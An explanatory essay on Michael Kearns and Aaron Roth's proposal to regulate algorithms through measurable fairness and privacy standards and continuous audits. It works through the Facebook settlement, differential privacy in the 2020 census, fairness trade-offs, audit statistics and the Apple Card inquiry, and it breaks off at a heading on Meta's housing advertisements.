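# Michael Kearns's case for regulating algorithms by measurable standards

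## What Kearns and Roth proposed to regulators

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth are computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who work on the theory of machine learning. Their book *The Ethical Algorithm*, published by Oxford University Press in November 2019, surveys research on building social values such as privacy and fairness into software for general readers. They explained what this research means for government in *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. The essay had been published by 14 January 2020, when they discussed it at a public event at Brookings. In the essay, they propose that regulators state in exact, measurable terms how algorithms should behave, and then test companies' algorithms against those terms continuously and automatically.

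### Why well-meant models cause harm

Most of the algorithms they have in mind are models, meaning decision rules that machine learning produces from data. Kearns explained the process through consumer lending at the January event, transcribed in Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020). A lender has records of past loans that show what it knew about each applicant and whether that person repaid. A data scientist chooses an objective, usually a stand-in for accuracy or profit, and runs a program that searches a vast number of candidate rules for the one that scores best on those records. The resulting model still makes mistakes, approving some people who will default and turning down others who would have repaid.

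Optimising a model for an objective ensures little beyond a good score on that objective. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine applicants in ten belong to a majority group and one in ten to a minority. One model errs on 5 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority, which makes 7.5 per cent overall. Another errs on 8 per cent of each group. A search for the lowest overall error selects the first model. Kearns and Roth write in *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a July 2020 letter that summarises their book, that minorities contribute less to the average error because there are fewer of them, so a model that cannot fit both groups well will fit the majority.

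Training a model on convenient data can do similar damage. Roth's example at Brookings was a commercial model for deciding which patients should get extra medical help. Its makers had no data on health outcomes, so they trained it to predict future medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the model selected them less often.

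Kearns and Roth see no ill intent or obvious negligence in this case, or in the case of a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women". If they are right that such cases are typical, rules aimed at bad actors will miss most of the harm. Roth said that deliberate racism in code would in some ways be easier to deal with, because regulators already know how to handle malfeasance.

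Kearns and Roth's alternative starts with a definition of fairness. Legislators can write "fair" into a statute and leave the hard cases to the courts, but a data scientist has to give a search program a mathematical condition. For a lender, it might be to minimise overall error while keeping the false rejection rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model turns down, within one percentage point across racial groups. Kearns told the Brookings audience that this is harder than the usual computation but well within the skills of people who already solve such problems. An outsider can also use the condition to audit the model, testing whether it complies and how far it falls short. Kearns and Roth want models to be both designed to meet the condition and audited against it, because a regulator who audits models that nobody designed to comply will find one failure after another.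 They leave it to society to choose the definition and how large a gap to tolerate.

A company could pick a definition and build to it without a regulator, and in November 2019 Kearns and Roth urged companies to do so. In *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*, an article for *Scientific American*'s blog network, they wrote that improvement depended mainly on companies' will to make it. The case for regulation depends on companies lacking that will, and at Brookings they gave two reasons to think companies often do. One is that acting would lose them money. Kearns said that if Google made sure it showed lucrative job advertisements without racial bias, it would predict clicks less accurately and lose revenue.

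The other reason, which is not in the essay, is legal. Roth said he and Kearns had talked with New York officials who were investigating claims that Apple's new credit card gave women lower limits. The officials told them that many lenders have the data to check for such a gap but choose not to, because the findings could come out in a lawsuit. Lenders also do not know what numerical standard the rules require them to meet, so a lender that checks may only create evidence against itself. Roth's account is second-hand and no lender is named, but the reasoning is plausible.

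A clear number would give a lender that expects to pass a reason to measure, but a lender that expects to fail would have as much reason as before to avoid finding out. Later in the same discussion, Kearns proposed a remedy that covers both lenders, a law or regulation requiring companies to audit their models for racial and gender bias, report what they find and let others audit them.

### The Facebook settlement

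The Brookings essay's main example of failed regulation is Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2011 agreement by deceiving users about who could see their personal information. Kearns and Roth point out that *The New York Times* and *The Observer* of London uncovered the violations, rather than the FTC. They add that the new settlement relied on committees and corporate procedures and had "virtually no technical mechanisms for enforcement". They see this as the usual American cycle, in which a regulator learns of the damage afterwards, levies a fine, issues new guidelines and then cannot see in real time whether anything has changed.

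The terms mostly support their account. According to the FTC's announcement of July 2019, Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review every new product for privacy before launch, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance each quarter. The technical duties included scanning Facebook's systems for unencrypted passwords. An outside assessor also had to report every two years, based on its own sampling and testing rather than mainly on management's statements. Neither requirement let the FTC monitor Facebook's systems in real time, and the announcement contains no numerical privacy standard for the assessor to apply.

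Later events fit Kearns and Roth's argument less neatly. In May 2023 the FTC said that Facebook had not fully complied with the order. As Ortutay reported in *Facebook was profiting off your kids’ data, FTC says* (2023), the agency cited the assessor, who had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the company's privacy program, so human oversight did detect some problems. The FTC also said that between late 2017 and 2019 children using Facebook's Messenger Kids app could sometimes use group chats and group video calls to reach people their parents had not approved. A regulator with a handful of test accounts might have caught that early if someone had thought to test group chats.

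Enforcement was also slower than detection. The FTC proposed to bar Meta, Facebook's parent company, from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta called the move a "political stunt" and challenged it in court. In May 2025 an appeals court allowed the challenge to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to reject Meta's attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the case, as MLex reported in *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Part of the dispute is whether the court or the FTC controls the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Continuous testing would speed up detection, but it would not have settled that question any sooner.

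### The regulator they describe

Academics and journalists were already auditing algorithms in 2020, usually as one-off projects and often in breach of the companies' terms of service. Kearns and Roth proposed making such audits official and permanent. The regulator would have black-box access: it could submit inputs to a model and see the outputs without seeing the code. It could investigate a claim like the one about Apple's card through a confidential, automated experiment. For Google's search results or Facebook's housing advertisements, the regulator's own programs would send carefully designed queries month after month and measure any bias. Existing agencies or new ones could do this work. Either way, staffing would have to change, because few people at these agencies have training in computer science, statistics or AI.

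Kearns and Roth cite a precedent in finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, have prompt access to trading data so detailed that their staff could work out the strategies of secretive hedge funds. The regulators use this data to look for insider trading and for "spoofing", in which a trader misleads others by placing orders without meaning to complete them. They may not use it for anything else, such as starting a rival fund.

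The precedent shows that firms can hand over their most sensitive data and stay in business, but it is weaker support for black-box access. A regulator with access to a lending model could test how it responds to made-up inputs. That is close to feeding invented prices into a hedge fund's model, which an agency doesn't do when it reads records of what traders did.

The financial sector has not settled how to run such a system either. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks trades in US shares and options, and Doherty called it controversial in *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The industry pays for it, and 29 exchanges and associations govern it. Legis1 reported in *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) that in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over its ownership and operation and to fund it with money appropriated by Congress,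 with comments due by 25 January 2027. Randall gives the aims as lower costs and firmer federal control in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). A technology regulator would also have to settle who runs the system and who pays for it, but without decades of securities law behind it.

### Objections and replies

Technology companies would object that their algorithms are trade secrets. Open access would let competitors copy a search engine or a news feed, and would help dishonest users and advertisers to game it. Kearns and Roth agree, so they would give access only to regulators, and only for legal and regulatory purposes. This answers the objection as long as the agency can keep the information confidential. But reporters would have no better access than before, a drawback that Kearns and Roth do not discuss. Reporters exposed Facebook's violations, and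 reporters at ProPublica drew attention to racial disparities in COMPAS, a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Under the proposal, the public would depend on the regulator to publish what it found.

The essay discloses that Microsoft supports Brookings's AI initiative and that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google give the institution general, unrestricted support. It also states that donations do not influence the institution's findings. Kearns later worked with Amazon. The proposal hardly favors these donors, since the essay names Apple, Google and Facebook as companies whose products a regulator might test for bias.

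Another objection is that a system no single company controls can cause harm. Kearns and Roth cite a study that found that Google showed advertisements for science and engineering jobs to men more often than to women. Part of the cause was that advertisers would pay more for women's clicks, which made women more expensive for employers to reach, so Google's algorithm was not the only cause, or even the main one. Kearns and Roth reply that measuring the bias is still the first step towards understanding it. That is true, but a regulator must then order somebody to change something, and the measurement does not show who that should be. In their July 2020 letter, Kearns and Roth acknowledged that fairness research tends to study isolated machine-learning problems, while unfairness usually arises in larger systems of people and software.

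Kearns and Roth's weakest answer is to the objection that the agencies lack the expertise. They concede the point in the essay and reply that there is "no viable alternative", since the gap between regulators and companies has been widening for a couple of decades. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that trying will work. They were franker in person, where Kearns called staffing the agencies a hard problem with no easy scientific fix. Roth said that he and Kearns had no "silver bullet" and no particular expertise in how to bring such agencies about or how difficult it would be. They claim expertise in the science of measurement, but have only outlined the institution that would use it.

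### The case for sector rules

New and Castro (2018) offered an alternative in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They opposed a single regulator for algorithms, arguing that harm in consumer finance differs from harm in health care and that nobody would want one agency to oversee all human decisions. They preferred to leave each sector to its existing regulator and to hold the operator responsible, meaning the organisation that uses an algorithm rather than the developer who wrote it. If an algorithm broke the law and did serious harm, the regulator would ask whether the operator had checked that it worked as intended and whether the operator could find and correct bad results. Penalties would rise with intent and harm, and an operator who had acted in good faith might face none. In a release from ITIF (2018),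 a technology policy institute, Castro warned that overregulation was the greater danger.

The two camps are closer on institutions than this suggests. Kearns and Roth would accept existing agencies, and New and Castro wanted regulators to hire more technical staff. They differ over whether companies already have good reason to find their own errors. New and Castro thought that most do, because a bank that turns away a qualified borrower loses money. A bank does have reason to reduce its total errors, but that gives little protection to a small group. In the invented example above, the lopsided model makes fewer mistakes overall, so if every mistake costs the same, the bank does better by keeping it. New and Castro themselves described a jobs website whose targeting uses postcodes and so favours one race without even the operator noticing. They treated this as an exception, whereas Kearns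 and Roth think machine learning ordinarily produces such results.

The accountability approach gives companies a reason to measure, which a numerical limit alone would not. An operator who never looked for harm faces a heavier penalty if harm is discovered. But a lender who finds a gap between groups still cannot tell whether it is unlawful, because New and Castro left their standard open to interpretation. Their argument about sectors is harder for Kearns and Roth to dismiss. Someone has to decide which mistakes count as harm in lending, parole or medicine, and how large a gap to allow. An agency that knows the field is more likely to choose well than one that knows only algorithms.

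## How fairness and privacy become measurable requirements

Fairness and privacy requirements must be exact enough to test, whoever sets them. Kearns and Roth think privacy research has made the most progress towards this, and in 2020 they put fairness research about 15 years behind it. Their preferred definition of privacy also had a large public trial in the 2020 US census.

### Why removing names fails

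Companies often say they protect personal data by removing names and other identifying details. In the mid-1990s Massachusetts released medical records without patients' names. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, matched them against the public voter roll, which gave each voter's name, date of birth, sex and postcode. She found the record of the governor, William Weld, and mailed it to his office, as Kearns and Roth recount in the Brookings essay.

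Blurring the details in published records does not guarantee privacy. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Kearns imagined a hospital that publishes patient records with ages given only by decade and postcodes cut to their first three digits. A neighbour knows that Rebecca is 55 and has been a patient there. Two records fit her, one showing HIV and the other colitis. A second hospital publishes records blurred in the same way, and three of those fit. Only the HIV diagnosis appears in both sets, so the neighbour learns Rebecca's condition. Each hospital judged its own release safe because it ignored what anyone else might publish.

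### Differential privacy

Kearns thinks a regulator would be too strict if it demanded that a study never harm the people whose data it uses. A smoker who took part in a study in the 1950s might have paid more for health insurance once researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, but they would have found the link without that person's record. Differential privacy, which four computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits only the harm that depends on one person's data being included.

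Take a procedure M that uses some randomness to publish statistics, and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

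In the Brookings essay, Kearns and Roth overstate this promise when they write that no observer should be able to tell "better than random guessing" whether a release used a particular person's data. That is true only when epsilon is zero, and then the results cannot depend on anybody's data. They corrected the wording to "(substantially) better" in their July 2020 letter. An observer who starts with even odds can guess correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52 per cent at an epsilon of 0.1, 73 per cent at 1 and 99 per cent at 5.

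The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. The essay's example is a company that publishes its average salary. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, a number everyone knows, and pays nobody more than $200,000. Changing one person's salary within that limit moves the average by at most $200. The company adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every $200/ε from the peak. Moving that curve sideways by $200 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

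With epsilon at 1, the noise averages $200 in size and is below about $600 in 95% of cases, which hardly matters if the true average is $60,000. With epsilon at 0.1, the noise averages $2,000. In a company of ten people, one salary can move the average by $20,000, so even with epsilon at 1 the published figure could easily be a third too high or too low. Small groups lose the most accuracy, and much of the later argument about the census concerned small places.

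Some harms fall outside the definition, because limiting what one person's record can reveal does not help when other people's records reveal the same thing. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns described how the combined running routes from soldiers' fitness trackers revealed a secret base in Afghanistan. He also cited the Golden State Killer, whom detectives traced through DNA that relatives had uploaded to a genealogy site.

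### The 2020 census

Kearns and Roth called the census the "moonshot" for differential privacy and expected the Census Bureau to apply it to every 2020 statistic. The Bureau ultimately added noise to more detailed figures, including those that states use to draw electoral districts, but not to the state population totals that determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

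A committee of senior career executives chose epsilon, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. Early test releases used 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing. After more than 600 trial runs, the committee raised these to 10.3 and 1.9, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June 2021, the committee chose final values of 17.14 and 2.47 for the redistricting data, a total of 19.61 (Census Bureau, 2021).

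Complaints from data users led the Bureau to make the last increase in epsilon, which reduced the noise. Users had found that the April test data were less accurate for tribal areas, and that errors differed between large and small places and between racially mixed and more uniform ones. They also wanted better figures on race, ethnicity and empty homes. The Bureau changed its processing as well, but refused requests for nearly perfect counts of individual blocks because these would have defeated the privacy protection.

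At such high values the formula guarantees very little. With epsilon at 17.14, e^ε is about 28 million, so an observer who started with even odds could in principle become almost certain. This is the worst case for all the redistricting tables on people combined. The real risk may be much lower, but epsilon alone doesn't show how much lower. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the protection achieved at these values is "harder to know".

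The loss of accuracy seems to have been modest for most purposes. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* that the 2020 method was about as accurate as swapping, the earlier practice of exchanging some households' records between places. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than those from other causes, such as missed households, but could be substantial for places with few people.

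Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, failed to get an injunction and dropped the case. In September 2025 Republican groups in Florida challenged both differential privacy and imputation, which fills gaps in the count with statistical estimates, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline. They filed a revised complaint about imputation, which the court dismissed in July for lateness and lack of standing in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026). The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, but the questions listed in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* concern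 only imputation and timing, so the case is unlikely to decide whether differential privacy is lawful.

By then the government had abandoned the method. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in all new Census Bureau statistics. The order makes coarsening the preferred method, which means rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories, and allows the Bureau to withhold figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, and attributes the ban to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The published 2020 figures stand. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

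In *An American privacy emergency*, Cynthia Dwork (2026) attacked the order as political and said it would weaken privacy, make statistics less useful, or both. She co-invented differential privacy, so she has a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check her argument about coarsening. She describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose, with invented figures, that the brewery in North Bend employs 40 people and the bottler there 10, while the brewery in South Bend employs 25 and the bottler 15. The government publishes only totals that combine two firms: 50 for North Bend, 40 for South Bend, 65 for brewing and 25 for bottling. It also publishes a total of 55 for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Adding 50 and 55 and subtracting 25 gives 80, twice the North Bend brewery's staff. Rebecca's neighbour also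 combined releases that looked safe separately.

Users will probably lose some data as well. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Census leaders said in August they were not discontinuing any products. But the leaders also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

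The census supports Kearns and Roth's claim that a precise definition improves the debate. Users could test the effects of a particular epsilon, object to them and get the number changed. The Bureau could also publish its code, which it could not safely do with swapping. But the final epsilon was too high to indicate much about the actual risk, and a cabinet department later overruled the officials who had chosen it. The department's order prescribes a method without setting a different epsilon or stating how much protection people should get, so an auditor has no level of privacy to test the 2030 figures against.

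### A limit on unequal mistakes

To define fairness, Kearns and Roth ask people to decide which groups to protect and which mistakes do the harm. Their lending rule, which limits the gap in false rejection rates, takes this form for two groups, A and B:

minimise error(h) subject to |FR_A(h) − FR_B(h)| ≤ γ

Here h is the model, and error(h) is the share of all applicants it misclassifies. FR_A(h) and FR_B(h) are the false rejection rates in groups A and B. The fairness tolerance, γ (gamma), is the largest gap between these two rates that the rule allows. A rule can also set limits for groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as disabled Hispanic women over 55.

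Kearns calls gamma, the largest gap allowed between groups, a "knob". At the January 2020 Brookings event he said it could be 1, 5 or 25 per cent. In his Carnegie Council talk, he illustrated the effect of changing it with an invented college admissions model. The most accurate model rejected every qualified applicant from the minority and almost none from the majority, a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. Setting gamma below that gap rules the model out and forces the college to accept more mistakes overall. Researchers can plot the lowest achievable error for each value of gamma, but Kearns said that choosing a point on the curve is "where science has to stop and policy has to start".

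Roth added that researchers may talk too much about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Real data are often so poor that better data would improve both, as with the health-care model that predicted costs instead of illness. Kearns pointed out that collecting better data costs money.

Gamma limits only the difference between groups. A model that turns down 40 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group passes even when gamma is zero, so a regulator may also want to cap the rejection rate for creditworthy applicants. That rate is hard to measure because a lender learns who repays only among the people it approves, and has to estimate how many of the people it rejected would have repaid.

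### Why regulate outputs instead of inputs

The older approach to fairness forbids a model from using race. Kearns thinks this fails for much the same reason that removing names from data fails to protect privacy. A model can infer race from other facts, and in the United States a postcode alone predicts it fairly well.

Forbidding the use of race can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In Kearns's admissions example, minority applicants are slightly more likely than the majority to succeed at college but have lower test scores because they cannot afford coaching and retakes. A model with one cut-off for everybody fits it to the larger group and rejects the qualified minority applicants. Separate cut-offs would be fairer and more accurate, but a college could apply them only by looking at each applicant's race. Kearns advises letting companies use any data they like but forbidding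 them to discriminate in the results.

US law makes this difficult for lenders, because it generally forbids them to consider race when they judge an application. Separate cut-offs for each race would clearly break that rule. The law is less clear when a lender uses race in past records to train a model that meets the gamma limit, but the finished model does not use an applicant's race. When an audience member at the Carnegie Council asked Kearns about this case, he replied that such laws are "a bad idea" and did not say whether the method would be lawful. Even a simple check requires knowing who belongs to which group, and federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so many would have to estimate it from names and addresses.

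### When definitions conflict

Satisfying one definition of fairness can mean violating another. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are creditworthy. In each group, the lender's model rejects 10 per cent of the applicants who are creditworthy and approves 20 per cent of those who aren't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 60 | 30 |
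| Creditworthy and approved | 54 | 27 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 62 | 41 |
| Share of approved who repay | 87% | 66% |

The false rejection rates are equal, so the model passes Kearns and Roth's test with gamma at zero. But it approves 62 people in group A and only 41 in group B, which looks unfair to anyone who wants equal access to credit. It also approves people in group B who are much less likely to repay, which looks like a lower standard for that group.

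Equal approvals would require 21 more loans in group B, where only three creditworthy applicants remain, so at least 18 would go to people who are not creditworthy. To reach 87 per cent repayment in group B without rejecting more creditworthy people, the lender would have to cut its mistaken approvals there from 14 to 4. That would require a model that is more accurate for group B than for group A, and the lender may have no way to build one.

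Kearns and Roth cite *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, in which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict. For scores that estimate each person's risk, they showed that three reasonable conditions can all hold only when the groups have the same overall risk or the model predicts perfectly. The first is that a given score means the same risk in every group. The second is that people who turn out to be good risks have the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for people who turn out to be bad risks.

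Kearns traced this work to the dispute over COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending. Critics showed that it was unfair by one definition, and its maker replied that it was fair by another. A regulator who asks only for "fairness" will invite the same argument. Specifying equal false rejection rates avoids this, but it means deciding that unequal rates of wrongful loan refusal matter more than unequal rates of approval or repayment.

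### Whether fairness can be formalised

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubt that a fixed formula can replace a court's judgment. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), they examined European Union discrimination law and found that judges rely largely on the context of each case to decide which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be to count and whether the defendant has a good reason for it. They still propose a standard statistic that companies could calculate and courts could use as evidence.

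Their argument is therefore an objection to deciding a case by gamma alone, but not to measuring the gap. A regulator could require a lender whose gap exceeds gamma to explain it, and a court could judge the explanation. Lenders would then lose some of the certainty that a clear number is supposed to give them. Kearns and Roth say that people must choose the definition of fairness, and Kearns called that choice in some ways harder than the science. He and his colleagues also found that members of the public disagreed about whether pairs of offenders were similar enough to count as equal risks. But Kearns and Roth expect society to make the choice in advance, while a judge can decide after seeing the facts.

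In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that researchers frame the problem too narrowly, because formal definitions of fairness cover a single decision and leave out the social conditions behind it. In the lending example, researchers using any of the definitions take as given that 60 people in one group are creditworthy and only 30 in the other. Green would ask why, and whether a different policy could narrow that difference or make a refusal less damaging.

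Kearns and Roth concede much of this. Kearns said at Brookings that a poor neighbourhood may be a bad credit risk because lenders have refused it loans for years, and that lending there for a while might make everyone better off. He added that researchers had done very little to build such feedback into machine learning. He also said that if police or courts are biased, "there's no algorithm to fix that".

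The concession matters for audits too, because auditors rely on records produced by biased institutions. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model trained to predict arrests will overstate their risk of committing crimes. An auditor who also counts arrests as crimes may find equal error rates and pass the model. The auditor needs a better measure of crime, which the algorithm cannot supply.

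## How an algorithm is audited, and what government tests have shown

Even when records are trustworthy, an auditor needs enough of them to tell a real gap from chance, and some of the most important records may not exist.

### A lending audit, step by step

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. The regulator has already chosen the groups, the error to compare (false rejections) and the largest gap it will allow (one percentage point). Its auditor gathers applications from people whose creditworthiness it knows, runs them through the model and calculates the share of creditworthy people in each group that the model rejects. The auditor must then estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance, because another sample of applicants would have given slightly different rates.

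Say the true rates are 10 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.15 × 0.85 / n)

where n is the number of creditworthy applicants in each group. With 1,000 in each, it is about 1.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors wide. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than about two standard errors as real, and an audit of this size would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 4.7 points and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors wide. That audit would miss it about four times in five.

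An auditor needs more data to show that a model is fair than to detect an unfair one. If the true rate is 10 per cent in both groups, the auditor needs nearly 7,000 creditworthy applicants in each to measure the gap to within one percentage point. A small lender may never have that many. An auditor who checks 100 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about five false alarms, even if the model treats all the groups alike.

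### What black-box access leaves out

Kearns and Roth are right that an auditor does not need the model's code. But to calculate a false rejection rate, the auditor must know which group each applicant belongs to and which applicants would have repaid, and the model's answers show only whom it rejects. Kearns and Roth make auditing sound easier than this when they write in the Brookings essay that comparing error rates between two populations takes only black-box experiments and "a small number of averages".

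An auditor who can only query a lending model can detect direct use of sex by submitting the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. This test will miss a model that relies on other information that stands in for sex. The auditor can also compare approval rates between groups, which requires realistic applications and the applicants' groups but no repayment records. However, equal approval rates are a different definition of fairness from those that depend on repayment.

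The essay's example of such an audit is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. The reporters obtained the scores of real defendants in one Florida county and looked up which of them later faced new charges. They did not, however, experiment on the model.

A lender has no repayment records for the people it turns down. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 women and 630 of them repay. If none of the 300 rejected women would have repaid, the false rejection rate for women is zero. If all 300 would have repaid, the rate is 300 out of 930, or 32 per cent. The regulator cannot narrow that range by sending more queries. The lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally reject and see who repays, but it would lose money on some of them. It could also look at how rejected applicants fared with other lenders, but those lenders will have offered different terms and chosen the applicants most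 likely to repay.

Kearns and Roth's technical work is clearer about what an auditor needs. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the auditor each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and the true outcome. The auditor doesn't need to see the other data the model uses, or even know that it exists. The audit can therefore work even if a company keeps that data secret, but missing outcomes are an obstacle.

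### Unfairness hidden in subgroups

The paper's main subject is a model that looks fair to each group but treats some combinations of groups badly. Suppose equal numbers of creditworthy applicants fall into four cells, with these false rejection rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| White | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All the mistakes affect Black men and white women, but an auditor who compares men with women, or Black with white applicants, finds no gap.

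Kearns and colleagues would limit unfairness to every group in a large collection that simple rules about protected attributes can define. For false rejections, their condition is

share(g) × |FR(h) − FR_g(h)| ≤ γ

Here share(g) is the proportion of all applicants who are creditworthy members of group g. FR(h) is the model's overall false rejection rate, and FR_g(h) is its false rejection rate for group g. If half the applicants are creditworthy, each cell in the table has a share of one eighth and a gap of 0.10 from the overall rate, so its unfairness is 0.0125.

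In this version gamma limits the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population, whereas in the earlier lending rule it limits the gap itself. With gamma at 0.005, a group with a 10 per cent share can have a gap of five percentage points. A group with a 1 per cent share can have a gap of 50 points, and a group below 0.5 per cent has no protection. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because nobody can estimate an error rate reliably from a handful of people. But the weighting gives little protection to a group as small as the essay's example of disabled Hispanic women over 55. A regulator who wants to protect them needs a separate limit on the gap itself, and enough data to check it.

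Searching for the worst-treated group can also take a huge amount of computation. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups by the paper's count, and 30 define more than a billion. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to the standard learning problem of predicting the model's decisions about creditworthy people from their protected attributes. If the rule "women over 55" predicts rejection well, it also identifies a group that the model treats badly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can solve this problem on every dataset, even for quite simple kinds of rule. But ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it well enough on real data, so an auditor can use them.

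Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer models with two programs, a learner and an auditor. The learner searches for an accurate model, and the auditor finds the group that the learner's models so far have treated worst. If the unfairness to that group exceeds the limit, gamma, the learner adds a penalty for it and trains again. Thousands of rounds produce a mixture of models, and a lender would pick one at random for each applicant. In theory, this mixture approaches the most accurate one that meets the limit, but only if both programs solve their problems perfectly, which real programs don't do.

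The researchers used the method to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, from records of 1,994 US communities. They protected 18 attributes, most of them racial. At one extreme, the model had an error rate of about 12 per cent and unfairness of 0.025. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error to about 21 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for calling every community low-crime.

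A regulator would probably choose something in between. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) cut unfairness on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 12 to 16 per cent. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that reduces a 26-point gap to less than five points. They also tested three other datasets. On every dataset except the one on law students, models trained to be fair on single attributes were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with the new method.

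These results come from small datasets, the largest with 2,053 records, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training. On one dataset, the contest had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The auditor program also takes shortcuts, so the true unfairness may be greater than what it finds. To check this, Kearns and colleagues treated only two attributes in the crime data as protected and tested 400 subgroups directly. The worst unfairness fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the shortcuts seem to have missed little in that simple case. A regulator could use such an audit to prove a violation, but not to prove that an algorithm is fair.

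### Three government tests

Governments have since tried parts of what Kearns and Roth proposed, with different measures and different access to data.

| | Apple Card inquiry | Meta settlement | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Credit decisions for women and men with similar credit records | Who could have seen a housing advertisement and who did | Rates at which hiring tools select or score people highly, by race and sex |
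| Numerical limit | None stated | Yes | None |
| Tester | State regulator with the bank's records | Meta, with an outside reviewer | Auditor whom the employer hires |
| Frequency | Once, after complaints | About every four months | Every year |

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Kearns and Roth suggested testing the card with an automated experiment, but New York's financial regulator used regression, an older method that compares people while holding other facts about them constant. It analysed data from Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results,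 and it found no unlawful discrimination.

The regulator had much more than black-box access. It read thousands of pages of records, interviewed applicants and made the bank explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In each case the bank identified factors such as credit score, debt or missed payments.

The result depends on what the regression held constant. The New York State Department of Financial Services noted that spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, sometimes because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. If the named spouse is usually the husband, women will have thinner records, and comparing women and men with equal records will hide the disadvantage. A comparison of false rejection rates could reveal it by counting the women who would have repaid but could not get credit. The regulator cautioned that its findings did not disprove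 unequal access to credit. It published its findings 16 months after the first complaint and gave no figure for any remaining difference between women and men.

### Meta's housing advertisements

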